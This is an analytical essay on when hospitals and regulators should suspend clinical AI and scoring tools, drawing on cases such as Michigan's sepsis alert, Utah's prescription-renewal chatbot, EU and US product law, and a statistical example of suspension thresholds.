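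Patients and treatment also change over time in the same place. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes an intensive-care sepsis model trained on patients admitted between 2008 and 2010. For every 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than at its original accuracy. An individual doctor is unlikely to notice a decline that takes nine years.

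### Michigan turns off its sepsis alert

The Epic model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and other information in the record. Before the pandemic, a fever in a hospital patient often pointed to a bacterial infection. Within weeks, COVID-19 filled wards at Michigan with patients whose fevers came from a virus.

Nurses reported that the hospital's sepsis alert was going off too often. The hospital stopped the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. According to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, the hospital's clinical AI governing committee made the decision because of false alerts. Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives.

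The best evidence about what the nurses saw comes from *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* by Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021). They counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, and lined up the hospitals' figures by the date of the first COVID-19 case. They used the same alert threshold throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

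| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column occurred because hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the healthier patients stayed at home. If the same 953 alerts a day had continued with only 6,634 patients left, the share would have risen to about 14% without any change in the model's accuracy. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, so staff had more to deal with when they were already under strain.

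Sepsis becoming rarer can't explain that increase either. As the invented cases show, when a disease becomes rarer and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the total number of alerts falls slightly. Either more patients were in danger, or the alert had become less accurate.

Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so they can't say whether the extra alerts were false. They point out that more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, and that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. Hospitals had also built their response to the alert around bacterial sepsis, and that response may have been wrong for someone with a virus. The committee therefore had good grounds to act, even though the common claim that the extra alerts were false remains unproven.

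Switching the model off probably did patients little harm. Digital Health Insights describes a Michigan study of nearly 30,000 patients in 2018 and 2019, which found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and rarely found any that staff had not already flagged. The model was therefore already weak when COVID-19 arrived. The hospital switched it off because of a surge in alerts, not because of its poor accuracy.

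The hospital could have taken the less drastic step of raising the risk score at which the alert appears, since each hospital sets its own. This would have produced fewer alerts, but the model would have missed even more patients. Wong and colleagues call Michigan's decision a pause, and mention neither a replacement nor a date when the alerts returned. During the pause, staff presumably had to recognise sepsis without the model.

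Michigan acted quickly compared with the other examples here, but simply counting alerts could have revealed the problem sooner. The share of patients with an alert across the 24 hospitals had stayed at 9% or 10% in the two months before the first case, but was 15% two weeks after it. Wong and colleagues counted only the alerts, not what staff did with them, so it is unclear whether tracking overrides would have given an earlier warning than the nurses did.

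*Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, recommends that hospitals set up a committee with expertise in both the AI system and its clinical use. Michigan already had such a committee, which helps explain how a complaint from the wards could lead to a decision within weeks. Karandeep Singh of Michigan co-wrote the supplement and also worked on the 24-hospital study, so the two sources are not independent.

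### How the Mayo Clinic looks for faulty alerts

At the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, override counts did reveal a problem. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of alert that interrupt whoever is using the patient's record. They used a reporting tool that came with the hospital's software to look at alerts staff had dismissed between January and June 2023. They left out drug interaction and drug allergy warnings.

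Of the 1,500 kinds of alert, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight had appeared at a steady rate throughout, while the other three had become much more frequent. A panel of more than 30 doctors, nurses, pharmacists, managers and software specialists then discussed why each of the alerts dismissed most often existed and why staff ignored it.

Doctors dismissed one alert 99% of the time. It told them to check which drugs a patient had been taking before admission, and it appeared whenever they opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it. Other alerts existed mainly to satisfy regulators or accreditors. About half of the interruptions had some connection with regulation or compliance, so the hospital could not simply switch off every alert that staff disliked.

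One alert appeared when a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Its overrides rose steeply in April 2023, mostly at one site, and eventually made up almost 10% of all overridden alerts. The expert panel did not recognise the alert, so Al Wahsh and colleagues set up two smaller groups to investigate it.

The technical group found no error in the alert's logic and no change to it during the period. The other group, which included clinical staff and managers from the site, found that Mayo had ended universal masking for COVID-19 around the time of the rise. The alert originally helped infection control administrators find patients who needed attention, but Mayo had later extended it to interrupt nurses and doctors as well. Bedside nurses thought this kind of monitoring was outside their job. Many were new, and the site's patients and infection rules were unusually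 complex.

Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing the alert only to infection control administrators, in a form that would not interrupt them. Bedside nurses would no longer have seen it, but the monitoring it was meant for would have continued. They call the changes an improvement but did not measure whether patients were safer or whether staff were less tired of alerts.

The override rate would not have singled out this alert, because staff dismissed the three rising alerts 95.3% of the time, on average, and the eight steady ones 95.0% of the time. The researchers found the problem by plotting the number of overrides for each alert over time and looking for sudden changes. They didn't need typed reasons to find it, but they had to ask people at the site to learn its cause. A required reason such as "not my job" might have given them a useful hint.

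The researchers excluded alerts that led staff to take any action, so their method would miss bad advice that everyone followed, as would any review of overrides alone.

### Removing race from kidney estimates

Doctors usually estimate kidney function by measuring creatinine, a waste product in the blood. For years, the standard American formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. In the studies used to develop the formulas, Black participants tended to have more creatinine at the same level of kidney function. The adjustment in the 2009 version raised a Black patient's result by about 16%.

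This mattered for transplants because American adults who are not on dialysis can start to build up waiting time only when their estimate falls to 20 or below. For example, the adjustment would raise a Black patient's estimate from 18 to about 21, so he could not yet start building up waiting time, while a white patient with the same blood test could.

Doctors and medical students objected that race is a poor measure of biology and that adjusting for it delayed care. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped the adjustment in 2017. A national task force recommended a formula without race in 2021, and the transplant network required hospitals to stop using formulas that included race in 2022. From January 2023, hospitals had to look for Black patients on their waiting lists who would have qualified earlier without the adjustment, and apply to have their waiting time corrected.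 By March 2024, more than 14,000 people had been credited with extra waiting time, an average of about two years each.

The authorities changed one term in the tool and left it in use for everyone. Suspending it entirely for Black patients would have left them without the standard estimate and might have delayed their care further. But the new formula tends to put kidney function slightly too low in Black patients and slightly too high in others. Correcting waiting times also moved some patients ahead of others, because it did not increase the supply of kidneys.

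The national requirement came five years after one hospital's decision, and the formulas had been in use for much longer. An override log could not have revealed the problem sooner. The adjustment was part of a number that doctors used to make decisions, so they had no separate recommendation to decline.

### Younger patients and the UK's liver score

In March 2018 the UK's transplant service, NHS Blood and Transplant, began using a score to decide which adult should be offered the liver from most deceased donors. The score estimates how much longer a patient would live over the next five years with the liver on offer than without it. The patient with the highest score normally gets the offer.

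Patients and some doctors complained that the score puts younger people at a disadvantage, and the dispute became widely known in 2023. One reason is that the score ignores everything after the fifth year. In an invented example, a patient of 30 would live for 4 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.8 with one, a gain of 0.8 years. A patient of 60 would live for 2 years without one and 4.3 with one, a gain of 2.3. The older patient gets the liver, even if the younger one would have lived for another 35 years with it.

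The transplant service kept the score. It defends the score by pointing to results for the whole waiting list, above all fewer deaths among people waiting. That is a strong reason to keep the score, and longer-range predictions of survival would be less reliable. But better overall results don't resolve the complaint, because a scheme can save lives in total while making one group worse off. The service could examine a longer time limit, or a separate rule for young adults, while keeping the rest of the scheme.

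Overrides are a particularly poor warning in this case, because surgeons can refuse only the livers that the scheme offers to their patients. If the scheme passes over a young patient, the surgeon has no offer to refuse, so the refusal data don't include the people with most reason to complain.

### Utah's automatic prescription renewals

In Utah, doctors called for the suspension of a chatbot that renews prescriptions before anyone had shown that it was harming patients. The state announced the pilot with the company Doctronic in January 2026. The chatbot asks patients about their health and renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covered 190 common drugs and excluded pain medicines, attention deficit disorder drugs and injections. Utah waived some of its own rules to allow the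 test.

The state's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the system was running. On 20 April it recommended suspending the programme immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and new drug interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on unsuitable drugs for months or years. Its letter did not mention any patient who had been harmed. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, noted that the list included blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

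The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases of the pilot. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each renewal soon afterwards, and in the third, physicians check only a random sample. The state considered the pilot safe because it was still in the first phase. It also said that medical specialists had reviewed the plan, that the board's role was advisory, and that the state itself could change or cancel the pilot.

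That answer addressed the present risk better than it addressed the board's main worry. The tool can do little harm while a physician approves every renewal, but the pilot is meant to remove that check. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon.

Unlike most of the other cases, Utah's pilot has figures on how often physicians disagree with the tool. In its first five months, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Doctronic's system proposed to renew 72% of prescriptions and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before renewing the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

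For every 1,000 requests, physicians asked for more information in about 65 cases that the system would have renewed. Not all of these were mistakes by the system. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. An earlier update, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, used analyses from Doctronic to rate the disagreements reported by then as a "minor-to-moderate" risk at most. It also said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. These findings are reassuring about the pilot as it then ran, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen without a physician's approval.

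The system could also do badly for one drug without much effect on the overall agreement rate. Suppose one drug accounts for 2% of proposed renewals and physicians query half of those. That drug would contribute only one percentage point to the 9% of proposed renewals that physicians queried. The state would find the problem only by breaking the figures down by drug.

The launch terms described by Becker's Hospital Review required physicians to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system could renew drugs in that class on its own. These checks should reveal common problems, but the sample is small and would probably miss a rare one.

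The state would not suspend the programme, but it did stop the system from renewing certain drugs. The state's slides mention one such drug, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports several, including a drug for irregular heartbeats. The slides are undated, so the number may have grown since they were made. None of these accounts makes clear whether the physicians' disagreements or outside critics led to the removals. Patients who took those drugs had to get their renewals from a clinician again, while the tool kept working for everyone else.

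Public Citizen backed the board's call to suspend, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards. By November the state had taken a different approach to a new pilot, in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels. HealthDay reports that Nolla was the first company to meet the licensing board before approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee reviews of the software's prescriptions. Physicians will check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the software sends them, and the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, after they are sent. They will then check at least 10% once a month.

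## What rules should govern a power to suspend a tool?

A hospital that wrongly suspends a tool can harm more patients than a doctor who wrongly overrides one recommendation, because the suspension takes the tool away from every patient in the group, including those it would have helped. Suppose a tool finds 100 cancers a year in one region that radiologists alone would have missed. If the region suspends it for a year, about 100 people will be diagnosed later, and most will never learn that the tool could have helped them.

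This is the main argument for requiring a reason for a suspension even where an override needs none. The objections to requiring reasons are also weaker for suspensions. A nurse may be unable to put her worry about one patient into words, but someone who suspends a tool for thousands of patients can't be relying on what she noticed about each of them. The time it takes to give a reason also matters less, because a hospital might see 100,000 overrides a year but only three suspensions, and it could spend a day explaining each suspension. Whoever later decides whether to switch the tool back on also needs to know what was wrong with it.

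But leaving a tool on also affects everyone in the group. A rule that required reasons only for suspensions would favour keeping faulty tools, just as a duty to explain only overrides favours following the tool's recommendations. An institution that refuses a serious request to suspend a tool should therefore give reasons too, as Utah did when it kept its prescription chatbot running.

The counterargument is that in urgent cases, professionals should be able to stop the tool first and explain later. The first person to see a danger is often a nurse or pharmacist in the middle of a shift, who can tell that something is wrong but not why. If she has to prove her case first, the tool keeps running until she does, and she may decide that complaining isn't worth the trouble.

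Both sides can have most of what they want if the initial suspension requires only a sentence or two of explanation, such as "The tool is recommending adult doses for children on ward 6." Someone with more time can then investigate and write the full reasons by a deadline. European and American product law already treats urgent cases roughly this way.

### Stopping a product by law

Under the EU's AI Act, deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, must monitor how it operates, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk, they must suspend its use and promptly inform the national authority and the provider or distributor.

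A deployer doesn't need proof under this rule, but not every error counts as a risk. The Act takes its definition of risk from EU product law, which covers dangers beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for a product's intended use. A cancer tool whose maker disclosed that it misses 5% of cases may be acceptable. The article's wording, suspending "the use of that system", also fits a complete stop better than a partial one, so it is unclear whether a hospital whose sepsis model fails only on a transplant ward could comply by switching it off there alone.

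*Article 79* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives powers to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale. An authority with sufficient reason to suspect a risk must evaluate the system, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company or deployer to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company or deployer fails to do so, the authority must take provisional measures, which can include a national ban. It then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, and if none of them objects within three months, the meas
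s count as justified. Under Article 82, the authority can also demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

The authority must state the exact grounds for any such order. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order.

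Article 79 has applied since August 2026, but it has little effect yet on tools such as those that assess benefit claims. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU has delayed most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which include Article 26. Until those duties apply, an authority can rarely find that a high-risk system has breached them. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), it can still use the same procedure against practices the Act bans outright and breaches of the Act's transparency rules.

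For AI in medical devices, European authorities would normally use the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies. It lets them restrict, withdraw or recall a device that presents an unacceptable risk, and restrict a whole category of devices as a precaution. Here too they must give their reasons, but in urgent cases they can act before hearing the manufacturer.

In the US, manufacturers carry out most device recalls voluntarily. A software patch that corrects a dangerous fault can count as a recall, so a recalled product may stay in use. If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause death or serious harm to health, it can order the company to stop distributing it immediately and to tell hospitals and clinicians to stop using it. The company can have an informal hearing within ten days on the order and on whether the FDA should require a full recall. These powers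 cover only software that legally counts as a medical device, which excludes much clinical decision support.

Regulators are poorly placed to notice when a tool that works in most hospitals fails in one because of how staff there keep records. That hospital is mainly responsible for noticing the failure.

### What hospitals have to have in place

American hospitals have plenty of advice about AI committees but few rules on when to switch a tool off. The Joint Commission, the main US accreditor of hospitals, issued guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health organisations and technology companies. The guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, recommends that a hospital make a group of staff formally responsible for its AI tools, keep its board informed, and check how each tool performs on its own patients. It also recommends more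 frequent checks for tools that are closer to decisions about care.

The guidance also calls for hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent organisation, which can share the lessons without naming the hospital. But it sets no rule about who may suspend a tool, for how long, or what must happen before it can be used again. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) notes that many details are left to health care organisations.

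In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a certificate for hospitals that meet its standards on AI. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the scheme is voluntary and assesses the hospital, not the individual tools. A certificate is therefore not evidence that a particular sepsis model works at that hospital.

In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) recommend that hospitals decide in advance who is accountable for final safety decisions about each tool, and plan how to pause, change or retire it in an emergency. One team would run the tool and another would oversee it, if possible with no members in common. They also recommend a searchable list of every clinical AI tool in use. Without one, a manager who learns of a fault may not know which wards use the tool.

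Joyce and colleagues point out that patients and their families are often the first to notice harm in ordinary care, but they usually can't see that a tool was involved. A patient knows she received the wrong drug, but not that software recommended it. This makes it more important that staff can raise the alarm easily.

### Any employee can stop the line

Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, has the best-known system of this kind. Its executives had seen workers at a Toyota factory in Japan stop the assembly line to fix a defect, and in 2002 they introduced Patient Safety Alerts. Any employee can raise one, and a senior executive has to respond. Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, the hospital's own account, says some managers feared that mistakes were so common in medicine that "we would never get the line started again".

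In an early case, a nurse noticed that a cancer patient had not had the heart scan and urine test that the hospital required before chemotherapy. The doctor told her to go ahead anyway. She called the head of cancer services, who told the doctor the nurse was right. The doctor then berated her, and she reported that too. The hospital took him off duty while it investigated, and senior executives thanked her in person.

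An executive who thinks an alert is unfounded can't dismiss it alone. In the original system, the head of quality had to agree, and she took doubtful cases to the chief executive. At first, the hospital accepted alerts only about significant events, but staff and executives argued for so long over what was significant that they were slow to fix the problems. In February 2005 it began to accept alerts about anything that might affect a patient's safety or wellbeing, and to grade them by severity. About 1% are red, for threats to life and other serious harm. Another 8% are orange, and the rest are yellow, for problems such as a broken lift or an out-of-date sandwich.

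By the end of 2014, staff were raising an average of 879 alerts a month, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. If the share of red alerts had not changed, only about nine of these were red. A hospital can therefore make it easy for everyone to raise an alarm without constantly stopping work, as long as someone senior sorts the alarms quickly.

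The system also failed badly. In November 2004 a technician preparing for a procedure filled a syringe labeled contrast dye with antiseptic. Both liquids were clear and stood in similar steel bowls. The patient, Mary McClinton, died 19 days later. Some staff had seen the bowls before and wondered whether the arrangement was safe, but had said nothing, even though they had been able to raise an alert for two years. Staff told managers that they kept quiet because nothing had happened after earlier reports, colleagues would shun them, or reporting took too long.

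The institute reports that liability claims fell by 74% between 2005 and 2015. It offers no comparison with other hospitals, so the alerts may not have caused the whole decline.

The Virginia Mason system is good at getting a problem to someone with authority, but most of its stops are small. The nurse delayed one patient's chemotherapy. Switching off a tool for a whole hospital could affect thousands of people, and it would be risky to let any one employee do that alone. A nurse could have the power to stop the tool for her own patients, or her ward, until a manager responds. In a similar scheme at PeaceHealth, an American hospital group, a nursing supervisor must respond within 10 minutes, and a specially trained member of staff must reach the site within 90.

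### Boards that can stop a clinical trial

Clinical trials rely on a few experts rather than on everyone. A data monitoring committee regularly reviews a trial's results and advises the sponsor, often a drug company, whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision. According to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), American rules require these committees in only one kind of study, but many large trials have one. An ethics board can also end a trial, as one did after the prescribing alert tested by Strom and his colleagues delayed treatment for four patients.

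A committee monitoring a trial usually agrees on its stopping rules before it sees any results. Otherwise it might stop the trial because of an alarming pattern that is due to chance. This risk grows each time the committee checks the data. Suppose a single test of a useless drug has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. If the committee runs that test at five points during the trial and stops at the first positive result, the chance rises to about 14%.

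Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a popular solution in 1979. Their rule requires very strong evidence at the first look and less at each later one. With five looks, the result needed to stop at the first is one that chance would produce in fewer than one trial in 100,000, and the threshold at the last is about 4% of trials. A trial therefore stops early only if the results are extreme, and the overall risk of a false positive stays at 5%.

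Data monitoring committees usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*. They can also recommend limiting a trial to a subgroup that the researchers defined in advance. Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* notes that committees should keep separate minutes for open and closed meetings, and that the FDA can ask for both after the trial. This lets a committee discuss worrying results in private while leaving a record of its reasoning. The advice comes from the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a non-binding draft.

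A hospital can copy trial committees' practice of setting rules in advance more easily than it can match the quality of their evidence. Those committees compare people who received a treatment with similar people who did not. A hospital that uses a tool for all its patients can't make that comparison, so it may not know how they would have fared without the tool.

### When 18 misses in 200 cases is bad luck

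Suppose a tool that looks for a serious disease on scans misses 5% of cases nationally. In one region it misses 18 of 200 cases, or 9%, where the national rate would give about 10 misses. Should the region switch the tool off?

If the tool works as well there as elsewhere, and each case has the same 5% risk independently of the others, the chance of exactly k misses is

C(200, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(200 − k),

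where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 200 cases the tool misses. Adding this up for every k from 18 to 200 gives 0.0121, or about 1.2%. Seen alone, the result looks like strong evidence of a local fault.

But someone may be watching 20 regions of the same size and have noticed this one because it looked bad. The chance that at least one of 20 normal regions has 18 or more misses is

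1 − (1 − 0.0121)^20 ≈ 0.216,

or about 22%. If the regions repeat the count every two weeks with 200 new cases each, luck alone will produce about six such results a year.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real faults. The last column below is for a hypothetical region where the tool really misses 10% of cases.

| Misses in 200 cases | Chance in one normal region | Chance in at least one of 20 normal regions | Chance in a region with a 10% miss rate |
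|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | 7.8% | 80% | 91% |
| 18 or more | 1.2% | 22% | 72% |
| 20 or more | 0.3% | 5% | 53% |
| 22 or more | 0.05% | 1% | 35% |

No threshold in the table is good enough for a long suspension. At 15 misses, somebody would raise a false alarm almost every time, while at 22, most faulty regions would go unnoticed. A short stop followed by a second count works better.

Whether even a short stop makes sense depends on how common faults are and on how well staff manage without the tool. Suppose it has a 10% miss rate in one region out of 20 and a 5% rate elsewhere. Then about 76% of regions that reach 18 misses really have a fault. Suppose also that radiologists working alone miss 7% of cases. If the region switches the tool off for two weeks, during which it has another 200 cases, there are two possibilities:

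- If the fault is real, radiologists will miss 14 cases where the tool would have missed 20, so the stop avoids 6 misses.
- If the 18 misses were bad luck, radiologists will miss 14 where the tool would have missed 10, so the stop causes 4.

Suspending the tool reduces misses on average if the chance of a real fault is above 40%. At 76%, it avoids between three and four misses on average. But if only one region in 100 had a fault, the chance would be 37%, and the region would do slightly better to leave the tool on while recounting.

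During the suspension, the tool can keep reading scans with its answers hidden while specialists check those scans for cases it missed. This second count covers only one region, already picked out, so a lower threshold is safe. If the tool misses at least 15 of the 200 new cases, the chance of a real fault rises from 76% to 97%, which justifies a longer suspension. If it misses fewer, the chance falls to 24% and the region should switch it back on. With this check, a false alarm leads to 4 extra misses, whereas suspending a normally working tool for a year would lead to 104.

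Real misses may not be independent, because a single faulty scanner can produce a cluster of them, so runs of bad luck may be more common than the formula suggests. A region can also record more misses because it follows up its patients more carefully. Before blaming the tool, somebody should check that the regions count misses in the same way.

### A stop in two stages

The example and the two working models support having different rules for the first stop and for anything longer.

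| | Provisional stop | Longer suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Staff for their own patients or ward; a senior manager on duty for anything wider | A committee whose members neither run nor sell the tool |
| Evidence | A credible sign of serious harm | New data that meet a test set in advance |
| Scope | Wherever the problem has appeared | The smallest group that the evidence supports |
| Time limit | About two weeks | A fixed period, renewable |
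| Reasons | A sentence or two at the time | A full written account |

If more people can suspend a tool, someone will act sooner, but there will be more false alarms. Requiring a manager to decide quickly on each stop limits the disruption from those alarms. A committee that meets once a month would be too slow to make the first stop. If a fault harms one patient a day, it would harm an average of 15 patients before the committee met. The staff committees that the Right to Override Act would create could request suspensions, but their role would only be advisory.

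**Scope.** A narrow suspension keeps a useful tool available for other patients, but it is harder to justify statistically. If someone splits cases by 20 regions and ten age groups, with 200 cases in each combination, there is a 91% chance that at least one combination will reach 18 misses by luck. The committee can reduce this problem by listing the groups it will watch in advance, as trial committees do. It should be quicker to suspect a fault when there is a plausible cause, such as a new scanner. Michigan's committee had a plausible cause when COVID-19 filled the wards with feverish patients.

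The decision to suspend a tool should include what will replace it, since the harm from stopping depends on the replacement. If radiologists alone missed 12% of cases in the example, even a tool that missed 10% would be better than no tool. The region should then keep it and have a second radiologist read the scans. In other cases, a hospital could return to an earlier version, use a simple published score, or show the prediction without a recommendation. If a hospital has relied on a tool for years, its staff may also be out of practice at working without it.

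With a time limit, a hasty suspension can't become permanent just because nobody reviews it. But if the tool came back automatically when the limit expired, a slow committee could expose patients to a known danger. One solution is to let a named senior manager extend the suspension once, with written reasons. Only the committee could extend it again.

Staff on the affected wards must hear at once that a tool has been suspended. A nurse who doesn't know that sepsis alerts are off might assume that none of her patients is at risk. The developer and other users should hear soon afterwards. A week after Mary McClinton's procedure, Virginia Mason told all its employees what had gone wrong, expecting that the press would find out. According to the hospital, other hospitals had the same unlabelled bowls and changed their practice months before the Joint Commission issued a warning. A confidential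 report that omits the hospital's name can also spread such a lesson, but it may reach other users more slowly.

**Who may appeal.** The EU and US rules on products guarantee a hearing mainly to the company. When a hospital suspends a tool, clinicians who find it useful and patients who depend on it have an equally good claim to be heard. Those who asked for a suspension should be able to appeal if it is refused. Filing an appeal should not by itself restart the tool, because the developer could then undo any urgent suspension by appealing.

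Before a restart, Virginia Mason asks whether the same thing could happen again. Since 2007, only a committee of the hospital's board has been able to close a red alert, and it sometimes sends executives back to do more. After Mary McClinton's death, the hospital put the antiseptic on swab sticks so that nobody could draw it into a syringe. Few faults in a trained model can be fixed so cleanly. Retraining may fix the errors on one ward while creating new ones on another. A hospital should therefore test the new version on the affected patients and on some others, without showing clinicians its output. It should judge the results against a threshold it chose before seeing them.

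### Suspending a tool to hide a problem

Professionals can dislike a tool because its warnings are correct. Suppose a tool compares surgeons' patients and flags one unit for missing signs of infection after operations. The head of the unit could complain of false alarms and ask for the tool to be suspended. If he succeeds, the infections will continue and the tool will no longer flag the unit.

A professional who votes to suspend a tool may well sincerely believe it is wrong. When Virginia Mason introduced its alerts, doctors argued that pneumonia in patients on ventilators should not count as an error, because complications were inevitable. People who believe that will think a tool is wrong when it flags such cases. Similarly, most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm, but they might still have voted to switch it off.

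Requiring a reason for the suspension helps somewhat, because someone can check a claim like "too many false alarms". If the head of the unit says that 90% of the flags are false, a reviewer can pick 50 at random and read the charts. Keeping the tool running with its display off during the suspension is a stronger protection, because it preserves the evidence. The reviewer should not work for anyone whose performance the tool measures.

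These protections should not make it dangerous to ask for a suspension. Someone who raises a false alarm in good faith should face no penalty, or the next person may keep quiet, as the staff who noticed the bowls did. Washington State law makes documents that hospitals produce for an approved quality improvement plan harder to obtain in a lawsuit. That encourages candour, although it can also keep injured patients from learning what the hospital knew.

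### When nobody wants to switch it off

The opposite danger is that those in charge know about a fault and leave the tool running. A developer may lose sales if it admits the fault. A hospital may have paid for a five-year contract or cut staff because the tool was doing part of their work. An insurer may save money when a tool recommends ending care too early. Such an institution can delay without lying, by asking for more data or referring the matter to a working group.

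Cathie Furman, who ran quality at Virginia Mason, admitted that executives there sometimes "just want to get rid of" an alert and close it before staff have solved the problem. They did this even though the hospital's leaders had publicly committed to the system. The board committee has the final say on red alerts, which makes this harder, but only about 1% of alerts are red. After Mary McClinton's death, the hospital also tied executives' pay to measurable improvements in safety.

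Article 26 of the AI Act has a related weakness. A deployer must suspend a system once it has reason to see a risk, so a deployer that looks less carefully is less likely to have to suspend. The duty to monitor is meant to prevent this, but an authority may find it hard to prove that a hospital should have noticed a fault if it never collected the figures that would have shown it. Independent oversight doesn't fully solve the problem either, because trial committees only make recommendations, and Joyce and colleagues' separate oversight team would still work for the hospital that bought the tool.

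Changing the default might do more. Before the tool goes live, a hospital could agree with the tool's developer that a certain number of misses leads to a two-week suspension unless a named executive signs a written reason to continue. In the regional example, the executive would have to explain why 18 misses in 200 were acceptable, and her explanation would be on file if the next count was just as bad. The contract should also guarantee that the hospital owes no extra fee for the suspension and can share its figures with regulators and other hospitals. Without the right to share them, the people who know most about a fault may be unable to warn others.
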